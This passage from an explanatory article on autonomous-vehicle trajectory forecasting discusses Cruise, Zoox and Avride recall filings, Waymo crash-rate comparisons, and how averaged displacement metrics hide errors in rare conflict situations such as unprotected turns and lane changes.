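The cases that matter most are also uncommon, even where researchers set out to produce them. In the experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, the shortest combination of distance and time put the oncoming car 90 metres and 4 seconds away. The 16 drivers faced it about 210 times and pulled out in front of the car only 11 times, too few for the researchers to estimate the distribution of response times. A forecaster trained on those turns could predict that every driver would wait and be right about 95 per cent of the time, while missing every driver who pulled out.

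## What has happened on public roads when a forecast was wrong?

Since June 2021, companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. A company also has to file a recall report if its software has a safety defect. The company usually owns the whole fleet, so the recall amounts to a software update. Recalls by three companies involve the manoeuvres discussed above: an unprotected left turn (Cruise), a car about to enter the road (Zoox) and lane changes (Avride).

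### Cruise: a left turn in San Francisco

At 11 p.m. on 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco towards Spruce Street, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review*. It entered the left-turn lane, signalled and began to turn on a green light. According to Cruise's crash report, as cited by Carrier Management (2022), a Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in the right-turn lane at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a 25 mph zone.

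Cruise said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with NHTSA, that its software predicted the Prius would turn right into the same side street as the Cruise car. To avoid a front-end collision, the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The Prius then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. People in both cars received treatment for minor injuries.

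Cruise argued that the right turn was a reasonable forecast because the Prius was in the right-turn lane. The car's speed pointed the other way. At 40 mph, or about 18 m/s, a turn with a radius of 10 metres requires a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{18^2}{10}\approx 32\ \text{m/s}^2 ,$$

more than three times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The Prius would have had to slow to about half its speed before turning. Unless it was already braking, its speed was evidence that it would go straight on. Cruise's report doesn't give the distance between the cars, whether the Prius was slowing, or what probability the software gave to its going straight.

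The report also leaves open whether the Cruise car should have started the turn. During a four-second turn, an oncoming car covers about 72 metres at 40 mph but only 45 metres at the 25 mph limit. A planner that assumed the oncoming car was obeying the limit would have badly overestimated the gap.

The police found the Prius "at most fault", for its speed and its use of the right-turn lane. The forecast was still wrong, and a forecaster has to deal with drivers who speed and ignore lane markings. NHTSA said the software could "incorrectly predict" another vehicle's path or be "insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*). The first is a forecasting fault, but the second could equally lie in the planner. Cruise left the form's field for the cause blank.

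Cruise and its regulator, NHTSA, also disagreed about why Cruise had filed the report. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise wrote that NHTSA had suggested the filing and that the company had agreed "in deference to the agency's position". NHTSA said the law required the filing. Cruise called the crash the only one of its kind in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A single event gives only a rough idea of the true rate.

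After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area they served. It updated the software in all 80 cars on 6 July and gradually brought the turns back. It told NHTSA that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision, but its report included no test results.

### Zoox: a car at the edge of the road

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas, causing minor damage and no injuries. According to the company's account, reprinted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, and the software predicted that it would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. The other driver stopped in the shoulder lane to give way, and the robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid the car.

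Zoox described the other car's approach differently in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), where it wrote that the problem arises when a vehicle "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway and then halts. It was reasonable to predict that the car would continue if it came quickly, but a confident forecast was unjustified if it was creeping. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the recall report covers a class of situations and the public statement covers a single crash, but neither includes the car's speed.

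Zoox was more specific than Cruise about the forecasting fault. Above 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed, and plan a path on that basis. If the other vehicle stopped instead, the robotaxi might be unable to respond in time. Even a contingency planner can be misled by an overconfident forecast, because it would prepare for a stop with a probability of 0.4 but may not prepare for one with a probability of 0.02. These numbers are only illustrative, as Zoox didn't publish the actual probabilities.

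A faster car also has less room to recover from a wrong forecast. Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, not counting reaction time. Zoox confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Its report doesn't make clear whether the forecasts got worse at higher speeds or the robotaxi had too little room to correct for a wrong one.

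Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later, it resumed service in areas where their top speed was below 40 mph. By 17 April, all 270 vehicles had new software, which Zoox had tested in simulation and on cars with human drivers. The recall covers software in use since August 2024.

### When the predicted intrusion never comes

Cruise's and Zoox's software both wrongly predicted that another car would move into the ego vehicle's path. In each case, the reaction to this false alarm contributed to the collision, rather than causing only delay or discomfort. The Cruise car stopped where the Prius was about to pass, and the Zoox robotaxi steered towards the side of the road where the other car was stopping.

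Braking without good reason also endangers the traffic behind. Shepardson reported that NHTSA opened an earlier investigation of Zoox in May 2024, after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions. NHTSA closed the case in April 2025, after Zoox recalled the software. The agency had also begun investigating Cruise for hard braking in December 2022. That case ended with a recall too, and when closing it, NHTSA listed four crashes with injuries.

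These investigations show that unnecessary braking can injure people, but they don't establish that wrong forecasts caused the braking. According to Smart Cities Dive, NHTSA opened the Cruise case with three reports in which the car braked for a road user approaching quickly from behind and a rear-end collision followed.

Ignoring possible intrusions would also be dangerous. If the Prius had turned right and the Cruise car had kept going, they could have collided head-on, which is why Cruise defended the decision to brake. It would have been safer for the Cruise car to wait at the start of the turn until the Prius had passed, because that would have avoided a collision whichever way the Prius went.

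### Avride: lane changes in Dallas and Austin

Avride's robotaxis have a human operator in the driver's seat who can take over. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened investigation PE26003 on 6 May, lists 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. Avride later reported 21 incidents. In videos of the crashes, NHTSA staff saw Avride cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects. They wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

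In some of the lane changes, the car hit a vehicle whose path should have been easy to predict. In one narrative from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an Avride car was moving from the left lane to the right when its right front hit the left rear of a heavy truck driving straight. Unless the truck was slowing down, the constant-velocity baseline would have predicted its path well. The Avride car may have detected the truck in the wrong place, or its planner may have left too little room. In a second narrative on Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car changing to the left lane hit the right rear of a pickup truck.

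A third incident depended more on another driver's intentions. According to the report on Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car was moving left when a car behind it moved into the same lane and tried to overtake. Both cars braked, and a box truck then hit the other car from behind. The Avride car had no reported contact with either vehicle, and the narrative doesn't include what the Avride software predicted.

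Avride said that most of the incidents happened at low speed and that other road users triggered many of them (Carrier Management, 2026). Jones (2026) also found that some crashes involved other drivers turning into the robotaxis. In another crash, the robotaxi merged into a van while avoiding a truck. Only one crash report noted that the human operator had tried to intervene.

On 19 August 2026, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company wrote that its cars could merge or veer into an adjacent lane without yielding or keeping a safe distance. It attributed this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". Avride used "with high confidence" to describe the manoeuvre, whereas Zoox had used similar words about a prediction.

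Neither NHTSA's opening document nor Avride's recall report separates forecasting faults from planning faults. Avride's remedy restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. These are limits on the planner, so they may point to a planning fault, but a company could also use them to compensate for poor forecasts. The case is therefore good evidence that lane changes went wrong, but weak evidence about whether poor forecasts were the cause.

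The dates also make it hard to tell how well the remedy worked. Avride said that updates released between 5 January and 26 March had fixed the problem, and that all its cars had them by 27 April. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), describes the recalled software as versions older than the January release. The incidents under investigation happened between December and April, and the public documents don't give the software version for each one. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, while the investigation also included failures to slow down.

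### What the filings leave out

The recall reports are the companies' own accounts, and none of the three includes the predicted paths, their probabilities or when the forecasts changed. Without that information, an outsider can't compute any of the usual forecasting scores or test whether a better forecast would have changed what the planner did. Crash narratives can be incomplete too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly every narrative they read for *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and some companies had blacked out the whole text.

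Filings also can't show how often forecasts fail, because a wrong forecast may not lead to a reportable crash if another driver brakes in time. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, NHTSA, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand and how they collided. A wrong forecast could cause many of those crash types, but so could a planning or sensor fault.

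Comparing companies by their number of recalls or crashes is unfair because that number depends on how far their cars drive. Avride said its incidents had declined relative to its mileage, according to EVwire's *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*. Outsiders need mileage figures to check such a claim, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

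### Crash rates at intersections

Waymo's crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. The newest figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo counts crashes between vehicles at intersections, whoever was at fault, and estimates how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues independently compared crash rates up to the end of 2024. Their closest category to Waymo's intersection crashes combines T-bone crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, with other angled collisions.

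| Source and type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: intersection, any injury | 271.3 million | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Waymo: intersection, airbag deployed | 271.3 million | 12 | 241 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues: T-bone or angle, serious enough to report to police | 50 million | 23 | about 59 | −61% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. It bases the human figures on police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction makes little difference. Without it, the expected number would be about 275, and Waymo's 15 crashes would still be about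 95 per cent fewer. Waymo does not adjust the airbag figures for underreporting.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the analysis, based on 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They also found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent, as quoted by ScienceBlog.

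Teoh and colleagues instead read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles met this standard, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes. For T-bone and angle crashes, the confidence interval runs from 41 to 74 per cent fewer than for human drivers. The estimated reduction is smaller than Waymo's partly because it covers a different period and includes crashes that only damaged property.

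Their comparison also has weaknesses. Judging a crash from a short narrative is subjective, and the human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo didn't operate. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Results also varied by city. Across all crash types, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on just two crashes.

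The same study includes Cruise but reports no crash rate for it, because the necessary mileage figures weren't available. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report, 12 were T-bone crashes, compared with 11 of Waymo's 64. This could mean that Cruise had more trouble with crossing traffic, or it could reflect where the two fleets drove, since most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco.

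Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes, where needless braking would be most likely to show up. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car and two in which a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle. False alarms may have contributed to some of these crashes, but a driver who follows too closely can also hit a car that brakes for a good reason.

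These figures measure the whole vehicle, including its sensors, planner and choice of routes, so they can't isolate the quality of its forecasts. They suggest that any forecasting errors Waymo's cars make at intersections rarely lead to serious crashes, though that conclusion doesn't extend to other fleets.

Critics also object to comparing the cars with the average driver. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepted that the cars crash less often but called "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate doesn't make a fleet safe, because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says it can't readily calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because there are no good figures for how many miles they drive.

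## Why can a good average score hide a dangerous forecast?

Crash rates measure the performance of the whole vehicle, and recall reports leave out the forecasts, so researchers usually judge a forecasting model by its average error on recorded traffic. A low average can hide dangerous forecasts for four reasons. First, easy cases outnumber hard ones. Second, a model gets credit for the best of its several guesses, even if it rated that guess improbable. Third, the error measures how far off a forecast was, but not in which direction. Fourth, scoring each road user separately allows combinations of predicted paths that would collide.

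### Easy cases outnumber hard ones

Suppose forecasters A and B run on the same traffic, of which 98 per cent is easy to predict and 2 per cent is hard. The table gives made-up figures for their errors in metres.

| | Easy cases (98%) | Hard cases (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.90 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecaster B | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.04 |

A ranks first, although its error is twice as large as B's in the hard cases. If those cases are cars turning across the ego vehicle's path, B is the better choice. A ten-centimetre error rarely matters when a car is following its lane, but a three-metre error at a conflict point can mean confusing a car that stops short with one that blocks the way.

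Real test sets are also unbalanced. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) sorts the 24,984 scenarios in the Argoverse 2 test set by how the predicted agent moves. The agent goes straight in 18,518 of them (74 per cent) and turns in 3,213 (13 per cent). If a new model's average error were a metre higher on turns but 17 centimetres lower on straight driving, the overall average would barely change. Only 463 of the agents are cyclists or motorcyclists, so an extra metre of error for each would raise the average by less than 2 centimetres.

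Waymo's soft mAP partly corrects for this by giving left turns as much weight as straight driving. But a left turn at an empty junction still counts as much as one across oncoming traffic.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ADE and FDE*, propose sorting the cases before averaging. They tested AgentFormer, a 2021 transformer that forecasts all agents together, on 9,041 samples from nuScenes. For each sample, the model used 2 seconds of motion to predict 20 possible futures for the next 3 seconds. Liu and colleagues ran each sample with and without the map, and grouped the results by the number of agents and the shape of the road. The table gives average and final errors in metres.

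| Group | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 1.86 / 3.89 | 1.98 / 4.21 |
| 1 agent | 2.07 / 4.67 | 2.24 / 5.16 |
| 2–3 agents | 2.02 / 4.30 | 2.16 / 4.72 |
| 4–8 agents | 1.86 / 3.88 | 1.98 / 4.15 |
| 9 or more agents | 1.82 / 3.71 | 1.98 / 4.17 |
| Straight road | 1.82 / 3.81 | 1.95 / 4.15 |
| Curved road | 2.26 / 4.97 | 2.43 / 5.41 |

With the map, the final error is 31 per cent higher on curved roads than on straight ones. The overall average hardly reflects this, because the figures imply that curved roads made up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the samples.

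When the model uses the map, its errors are lowest in the most crowded scenes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that denser traffic helps prediction. Lower speeds could also explain this, since a slow car travels less far in three seconds and its forecast can't be as far off. A small error in metres is therefore weak evidence that a crowded junction is easy to predict. Without the map, the final error is slightly higher with 9 or more agents than with 4 to 8. Liu and colleagues think that extra agents can give misleading signals, which the map helps the model filter out.

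Liu and colleagues also conclude that AgentFormer relies more on the map when the road curves. That result depends on their measure, which divides the map's benefit by the square root of the error. But removing the map raises the final error by about 9 per cent on both kinds of road.

This kind of sorting is useful, but none of the groups isolates conflicts between road users. For example, a curved road may be empty, while a straight one may have a car pulling out. Liu and colleagues would accept a model for safety-critical use only if it does well in every group, but they don't define a passing score. They also tested only one model, so their results don't show whether sorting would change how models rank.

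### The riskiest one per cent

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, sort cases by danger. SAIL is also the name of their forecaster, which they train to give extra attention to rare cases. They measure how close an agent comes to a collision with any neighbour $j$ at any time $t$:

$$\text{risk}=\max_{t,j}\frac{\max(0,\,-\Delta c_j\cdot\Delta v_j)}{\lVert\Delta c_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta c_j$ is the neighbour's position relative to the agent and $\Delta v_j$ is its relative velocity. Two cars that are 20 metres apart and closing head-on at 10 m/s have a risk of 0.5 per second, so they would collide in two seconds if neither changed course or speed.

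The next table compares SAIL with Q-EANet, a model from 2024, on six-second nuScenes forecasts. It gives minFDE in metres.

| Cases | Q-EANet | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Riskiest 1% | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| Riskiest 2% | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Riskiest 5% | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Abrupt lane changes | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Sharp turns | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Normal driving | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the riskiest 1 per cent of cases, SAIL's final error is 70 per cent above its overall average. Abrupt lane changes and sharp turns are also much harder to predict than normal driving. The published averages are slightly inconsistent, because SAIL's error of 0.79 metres outside the riskiest 5 per cent should give an overall average of about 0.82 metres, but the published figure is 0.88. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between risky and ordinary cases.

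The error is lower in the riskiest 1 per cent of cases than in the riskiest 2 per cent. Rao and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous cases include some predictable ones, such as a car that keeps following another too closely. They also compared the riskiest 5 per cent of cases with the 5 per cent that Trajectron++, an older learned model, predicted worst. Of all the cases in either group, only 1.4 per cent were in both. For two groups of that size picked at random, the figure would be about 2.6 per cent, so a list of a model's largest errors cannot replace a list of dangerous situations.

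Rao and colleagues also report a real case like that of forecasters A and B. They gave five models five guesses each and looked at the 1 per cent of cases in which each model's final error was largest. An implementation of MTR, a widely used transformer, had the lowest minADE over all cases, at 1.15 metres against SAIL's 1.18. In each model's worst 1 per cent, MTR's minADE was 7.84 metres and SAIL's was 6.84. SAIL and a model called LAformer tied on overall minFDE at 2.42 metres, but in their worst cases LAformer's was 19.0 metres and SAIL's was 17.2.

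### The best of six guesses

When a forecaster offers six possible paths, minADE and minFDE are calculated from the one closest to the path actually driven. Suppose a driver is waiting at a junction. Five of the six paths show the car staying at the line, with a combined probability of 0.99, and one shows it pulling out, with a probability of 0.01. If the driver pulls out along exactly that path, the minFDE is zero and the forecast counts as a hit. But the self-driving car has to act before anyone knows which path is right, and a planner that relied on the most probable one would have planned for the other car to wait.

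Extra guesses improve the score. SAIL's final error on nuScenes is 6.45 metres for its most probable path, 2.42 metres for the best of five and 1.99 metres for the best of ten. The 0.88 metres in the table above is probably for the best of 25, since Rao and colleagues had SAIL produce 25 paths.

*Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) lists published results on the Argoverse 2 test set for models allowed one guess and six guesses. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave its best path. The results for five of the models show what this metric does and doesn't correct. All values are in metres.

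| Model | Most probable path (minFDE₁) | Best of six (minFDE₆) | Brier-minFDE₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPL | 5.50 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| HPTR | 4.61 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| Forecast-MAE | 4.36 | 1.39 | 2.03 |
| MTR | 4.39 | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| QCNet | 4.30 | 1.29 | 1.91 |

MTR ranks last on best-of-six error but second on Brier-minFDE, because it assigns probabilities better and so receives a smaller penalty. But the penalty barely separates SIMPL and HPTR. They tie on best-of-six error and differ by only 2 centimetres on Brier-minFDE, even though SIMPL's most probable path ends 89 centimetres further from the true endpoint than HPTR's.

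One reason is that the penalty can never exceed 1 metre. For the driver who pulled out, it is $(1-0.01)^2=0.98$. Suppose forecaster C gives the correct future a probability of 0.01 and places its end point within 0.5 metres, while forecaster D gives it 0.9 and misses by 1.5 metres:

$$\text{C}: 0.5+(1-0.01)^2=1.48,\qquad \text{D}: 1.5+(1-0.9)^2=1.51$$

C scores better, even though a planner would probably have ignored its correct guess.

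The penalty also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. It is 0.98 for a probability of 1 per cent and 0.81 for 10 per cent, yet a contingency planner might well prepare for a 10 per cent risk and not a 1 per cent one. Negative log-likelihood separates them better, since $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.6 and $-\ln 0.1$ is 2.3.

Another remedy is to average the error over all the guesses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, do this because nobody can know in advance which guess will be the most accurate, and because scoring only the best guess favours "lucky" samples. They filmed a merging section in Nanjing, China, by drone for a year and recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers getting round them. In 79 per cent of these lane changes, at least one driver in the target lane refused to give way, compared with 22 per cent of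 the lane changes drivers made by choice in normal traffic.

For CVAE+T, one of the models tested, scoring only the closest path would have hidden how inaccurate most of the others were. In a case where the driver behind didn't yield, some of its 100 sampled paths matched the real one, but most diverged widely. Its average error was 0.82 metres, worse than the 0.61 metres of CS-LSTM, an older model that makes a single forecast.

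Across the whole test set, CVAE+T had a slightly lower average final error after five seconds than CS-LSTM (2.15 metres against 2.20), but it more often predicted a crash that never happened (5.1 per cent of cases against 3.1). The crash comparison puts CVAE+T at a disadvantage, because a case counted as a false crash if any of its 20 sampled paths hit another vehicle, while CS-LSTM predicted only one path.

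Averaging has a serious drawback at junctions, because it discourages a forecaster from keeping two futures open. Suppose a driver pulls out 30 per cent of the time, and the end points for waiting and going are 12 metres apart. A forecaster whose 20 guesses all show waiting has an expected error of $0.3\times 12=3.6$ metres. If it instead lets 14 guesses wait and 6 go, which matches the true odds, the expected error is

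$$0.7\times(0.3\times 12)+0.3\times(0.7\times 12)=5.04\ \text{metres}.$$

The average favours the forecaster that never predicts the dangerous future.

Taking the minimum error over many guesses has the opposite bias. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) reports that critics have shown that a model optimised for the best of many guesses learns the square root of the true probability density instead of the density. If one end point is nine times as likely as another, the model predicts that it is only three times as likely. It therefore overestimates the probability of unlikely futures, which may make a planner hesitate unnecessarily.

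### A metre towards the ego vehicle or away from it

Displacement error measures how far a predicted path is from the recorded one, but not which side it is on. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving beside another car, with 1.8 metres between them. A forecast that places the other car 1 metre too close leaves a gap of 0.8 metres, and one that places it 1 metre too far away leaves 2.8 metres. Both have an error of 1 metre, but only the forecast that is too close is likely to make the ego vehicle brake or swerve.

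The same applies to timing. Suppose an oncoming car at 12.5 m/s will reach the conflict point in 4.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to clear it. A forecast that has the car arriving a second early or a second late is wrong by 12.5 metres either way. The late forecast makes the real margin of 0.5 seconds look like a comfortable 1.5, whereas the early one would lead the ego vehicle to wait.

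Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, tried to build this difference into the score. They fitted a cost function to simulated driving, with terms for reaching the goal, steering and braking effort, and closeness to other vehicles. They then calculated how sensitive the cost is to each predicted position. In a head-on encounter, they compared two forecasts with identical displacement errors. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that steered away, and 0.57 for the path the other vehicle actually took.

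They multiply the ordinary error by a weight that depends on these sensitivities:

$$f=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{predicted}}-g_{\text{recorded}})$$

The weight is 1.33 for the forecast that veers in and 1 for the one that steers away, so the error towards the ego vehicle counts a third more. (Ivanovic and Pavone put the difference at 25 per cent.)

This weight penalises false alarms but not missed dangers. If another car cut in after the forecaster had predicted that it would stay clear, the predicted sensitivity would be lower than the recorded one and the weight would stay at 1. False alarms matter, as the Cruise and Zoox collisions show, but a safety score must also penalise missed dangers. Ivanovic and Pavone present their metric as a proof of concept and allow for other weights.

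*LMR* (2023) offers a simpler correction based on lanes, because a sideways error can put a predicted car in the oncoming lane, while an equally large error along the road may do little harm. Its Lane Miss Rate counts a prediction as a hit only if it falls in the same lane segment as the recorded end point. This catches a forecast in the wrong lane, but it still treats arriving too early and arriving too late alike. It therefore misses the main danger in an unprotected turn, where the path is usually obvious but the timing isn't.

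### Paths that would collide with each other

Marginal scores can combine paths from different predicted futures, which is why a predicted crash and an orderly crossing had the same minADE in the earlier crossroads example. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) also found that choosing the closest path for each agent on Argoverse 2 gave the best final error and miss rate but a poor collision rate.

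Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, measured the effect for pedestrians. They had AgentFormer predict 20 possible futures for each scene in the ETH and UCY datasets, which show people walking in five public places. Its average error was 0.23 metres when they picked the best future for each pedestrian separately, and 0.38 metres when they picked the single best future for everyone. The error in final position rose from 0.39 to 0.75 metres. In the predicted futures, at least 6 per cent of the pedestrians collided with someone, compared with 0.5 per cent in the recordings.

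The gap between marginal and joint errors depends heavily on how crowded the scene is. With 1.4 pedestrians per scene on average, AgentFormer's joint final error was 6 per cent higher than its marginal one. With 26 pedestrians, the joint error was nearly three times the marginal one. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because any one of the 20 predicted futures is far less likely to be right about all 26 people than about one. A large joint error therefore does not prove that a model misunderstands how people interact.

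Weng and colleagues then retrained AgentFormer with an added term for joint error. Joint average error fell by 7 per cent, and there were fewer predicted collisions. But the marginal average error, which scores each agent separately, rose from 0.233 to 0.245 metres, so the improved model would have ranked lower on a leaderboard that uses that measure.

Joint distance scores don't show whether a forecast is safe either. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) adapted one forecaster to joint prediction in several ways and tested the versions on Argoverse 2.

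| Version | Joint final error (minSFDE₆) | Agents in predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal forecasts, recombined | 2.46 m | 0.94% |
| Transformer decoder with joint training | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| Generative model (random samples of the scene) | 2.01 m | 1.53% |

The version with the lowest joint error has nearly twice the collision rate of the transformer version. A low collision rate can also mislead. In one scene where a car had to give way to another, the transformer version predicted a future in which both cars suddenly drove backwards. None of its six futures included the left turn that one driver actually made. The generative model had the car give way in all six of its futures.

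Liu and colleagues found predicted crashes in two nuScenes scenes, scene-0018 and scene-0301, both complex junctions with few other agents. AgentFormer's predicted paths led to crashes even with the map, and to several collisions without it. Liu and colleagues argue that this model would have passed on the standard metrics. But they also describe the two scenes as having large errors, so checking displacement error scene by scene would probably have flagged them. Averaging over 9,041 samples hid these errors. Two selected scenes also can't show how often AgentFormer predicts a crash.

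### The case for average scores

Computing an average score requires only recorded traffic and the model's output, with no simulator, test track or human reviewers. Anyone who runs the same model on the same recordings also gets the same score. When Xu and colleagues published MoCAR in October 2026, they could compare it with years of earlier models on one test set.

The best-of-six rule has a practical justification. Some generative models produce sample paths without probabilities. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Bird's-Eye-View Datasets* (2024) acknowledges that taking the best of many guesses ignores probability, but notes that it allows these models to be compared with other models.

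In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) criticise displacement error as a guide to how well a car will drive, but they accept that it is often sufficient in simple scenes such as highways.

Public test data also make it easier to see which errors an average hides. The organisers of Argoverse 2 originally kept the test set's recorded futures on a server, which made it hard to tune a model to them. The organisers have since released these futures, so researchers can now break down a model's errors by manoeuvre, as *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* does. However, developers can now also tune their models to the test set.

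Average scores are most useful for identifying weak models. If hard cases make up 2 per cent of the data, they alone could produce a 0.5-metre difference in the average only if the models differed by 25 metres in those cases. A 0.5-metre gap therefore almost certainly means that one model is also worse in ordinary traffic. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, FRM, an older model, misses the end point in 29 per cent of Argoverse 2 cases, against 16 per cent for QCNet. That difference is enough to prefer QCNet without a special junction test. But a gap of 4 centimetres in the average, like the one between forecasters A and B, can hide a 3-metre difference in the hard cases.

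## Do forecasters predict who goes first?

When two cars head for the same conflict point, the planner mainly needs a correct prediction of which will pass first. Displacement errors measure this only indirectly, since a forecast can put both cars within a few metres of where they ended up and still reverse the order. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) scored the predicted order directly, testing AgentFormer, a joint forecaster from 2021, on nuScenes. AgentFormer's most likely forecast got the order right less often than the constant-velocity baseline.

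### Finding the pairs that meet

Most pairs of cars in a recording never compete for space, because they drive in separate lanes or one follows the other. To find the pairs that do, Hugenholtz and colleagues compare every recorded position of one car with every recorded position of the other, regardless of time. Positions less than 1.5 metres apart mark a stretch of road that both cars use. A pair counts as safety-critical if both cars start outside this shared stretch and reach it within 6 seconds of each other. These criteria keep merges and crossings and remove ordinary car-following.

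| Filter | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All theoretical pairs in the training and validation scenes | 18,299 |
| Both cars appear in the recording together | 16,756 |
| Both cars reach a shared stretch later on | 730 |
| They arrive within 6 seconds of each other | 351 |
| The scene belongs to the validation set | 41 |

The 351 safety-critical pairs make up 2.1 per cent of the 16,756. Only 41 were available for testing, because the rest come from the training set. The label "safety-critical" is too broad, since two cars that pass the same spot five seconds apart are in little danger. The filter also drops any driver still waiting when the recording ends, because that car has not yet reached the shared stretch.

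### How rotation encodes the order

Suppose car A drives east towards a crossroads and car B drives north, and both are 20 metres from the conflict point. A is north-west of B, at 135 degrees measured anticlockwise from east. If A goes first, it passes in front of B, and by the time A is 20 metres past the conflict point and B is 10 metres short of it, the direction from B to A has rotated 108 degrees clockwise, through north, to 27 degrees. If B goes first by the same margin, the direction rotates 108 degrees anticlockwise.

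Hugenholtz and colleagues add up these changes over the whole path:

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the direction from one car to the other at step $t$. A negative total means clockwise rotation and a positive total means anticlockwise. The sign that corresponds to "A first" depends on the layout, but at any given crossing the two orders normally produce opposite signs. The paper calls the two directions *homotopy classes*, a term from topology. Paths in one class can't be bent into paths in the other without a collision.

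The method comes from earlier work that had a third class, "static", for pairs that hardly rotate. Hugenholtz and colleagues removed that class, so every forecast is assigned an order, even one in which neither car reaches the junction. A rotation of 5 degrees therefore counts as much as one of 108.

### Which orders are still possible?

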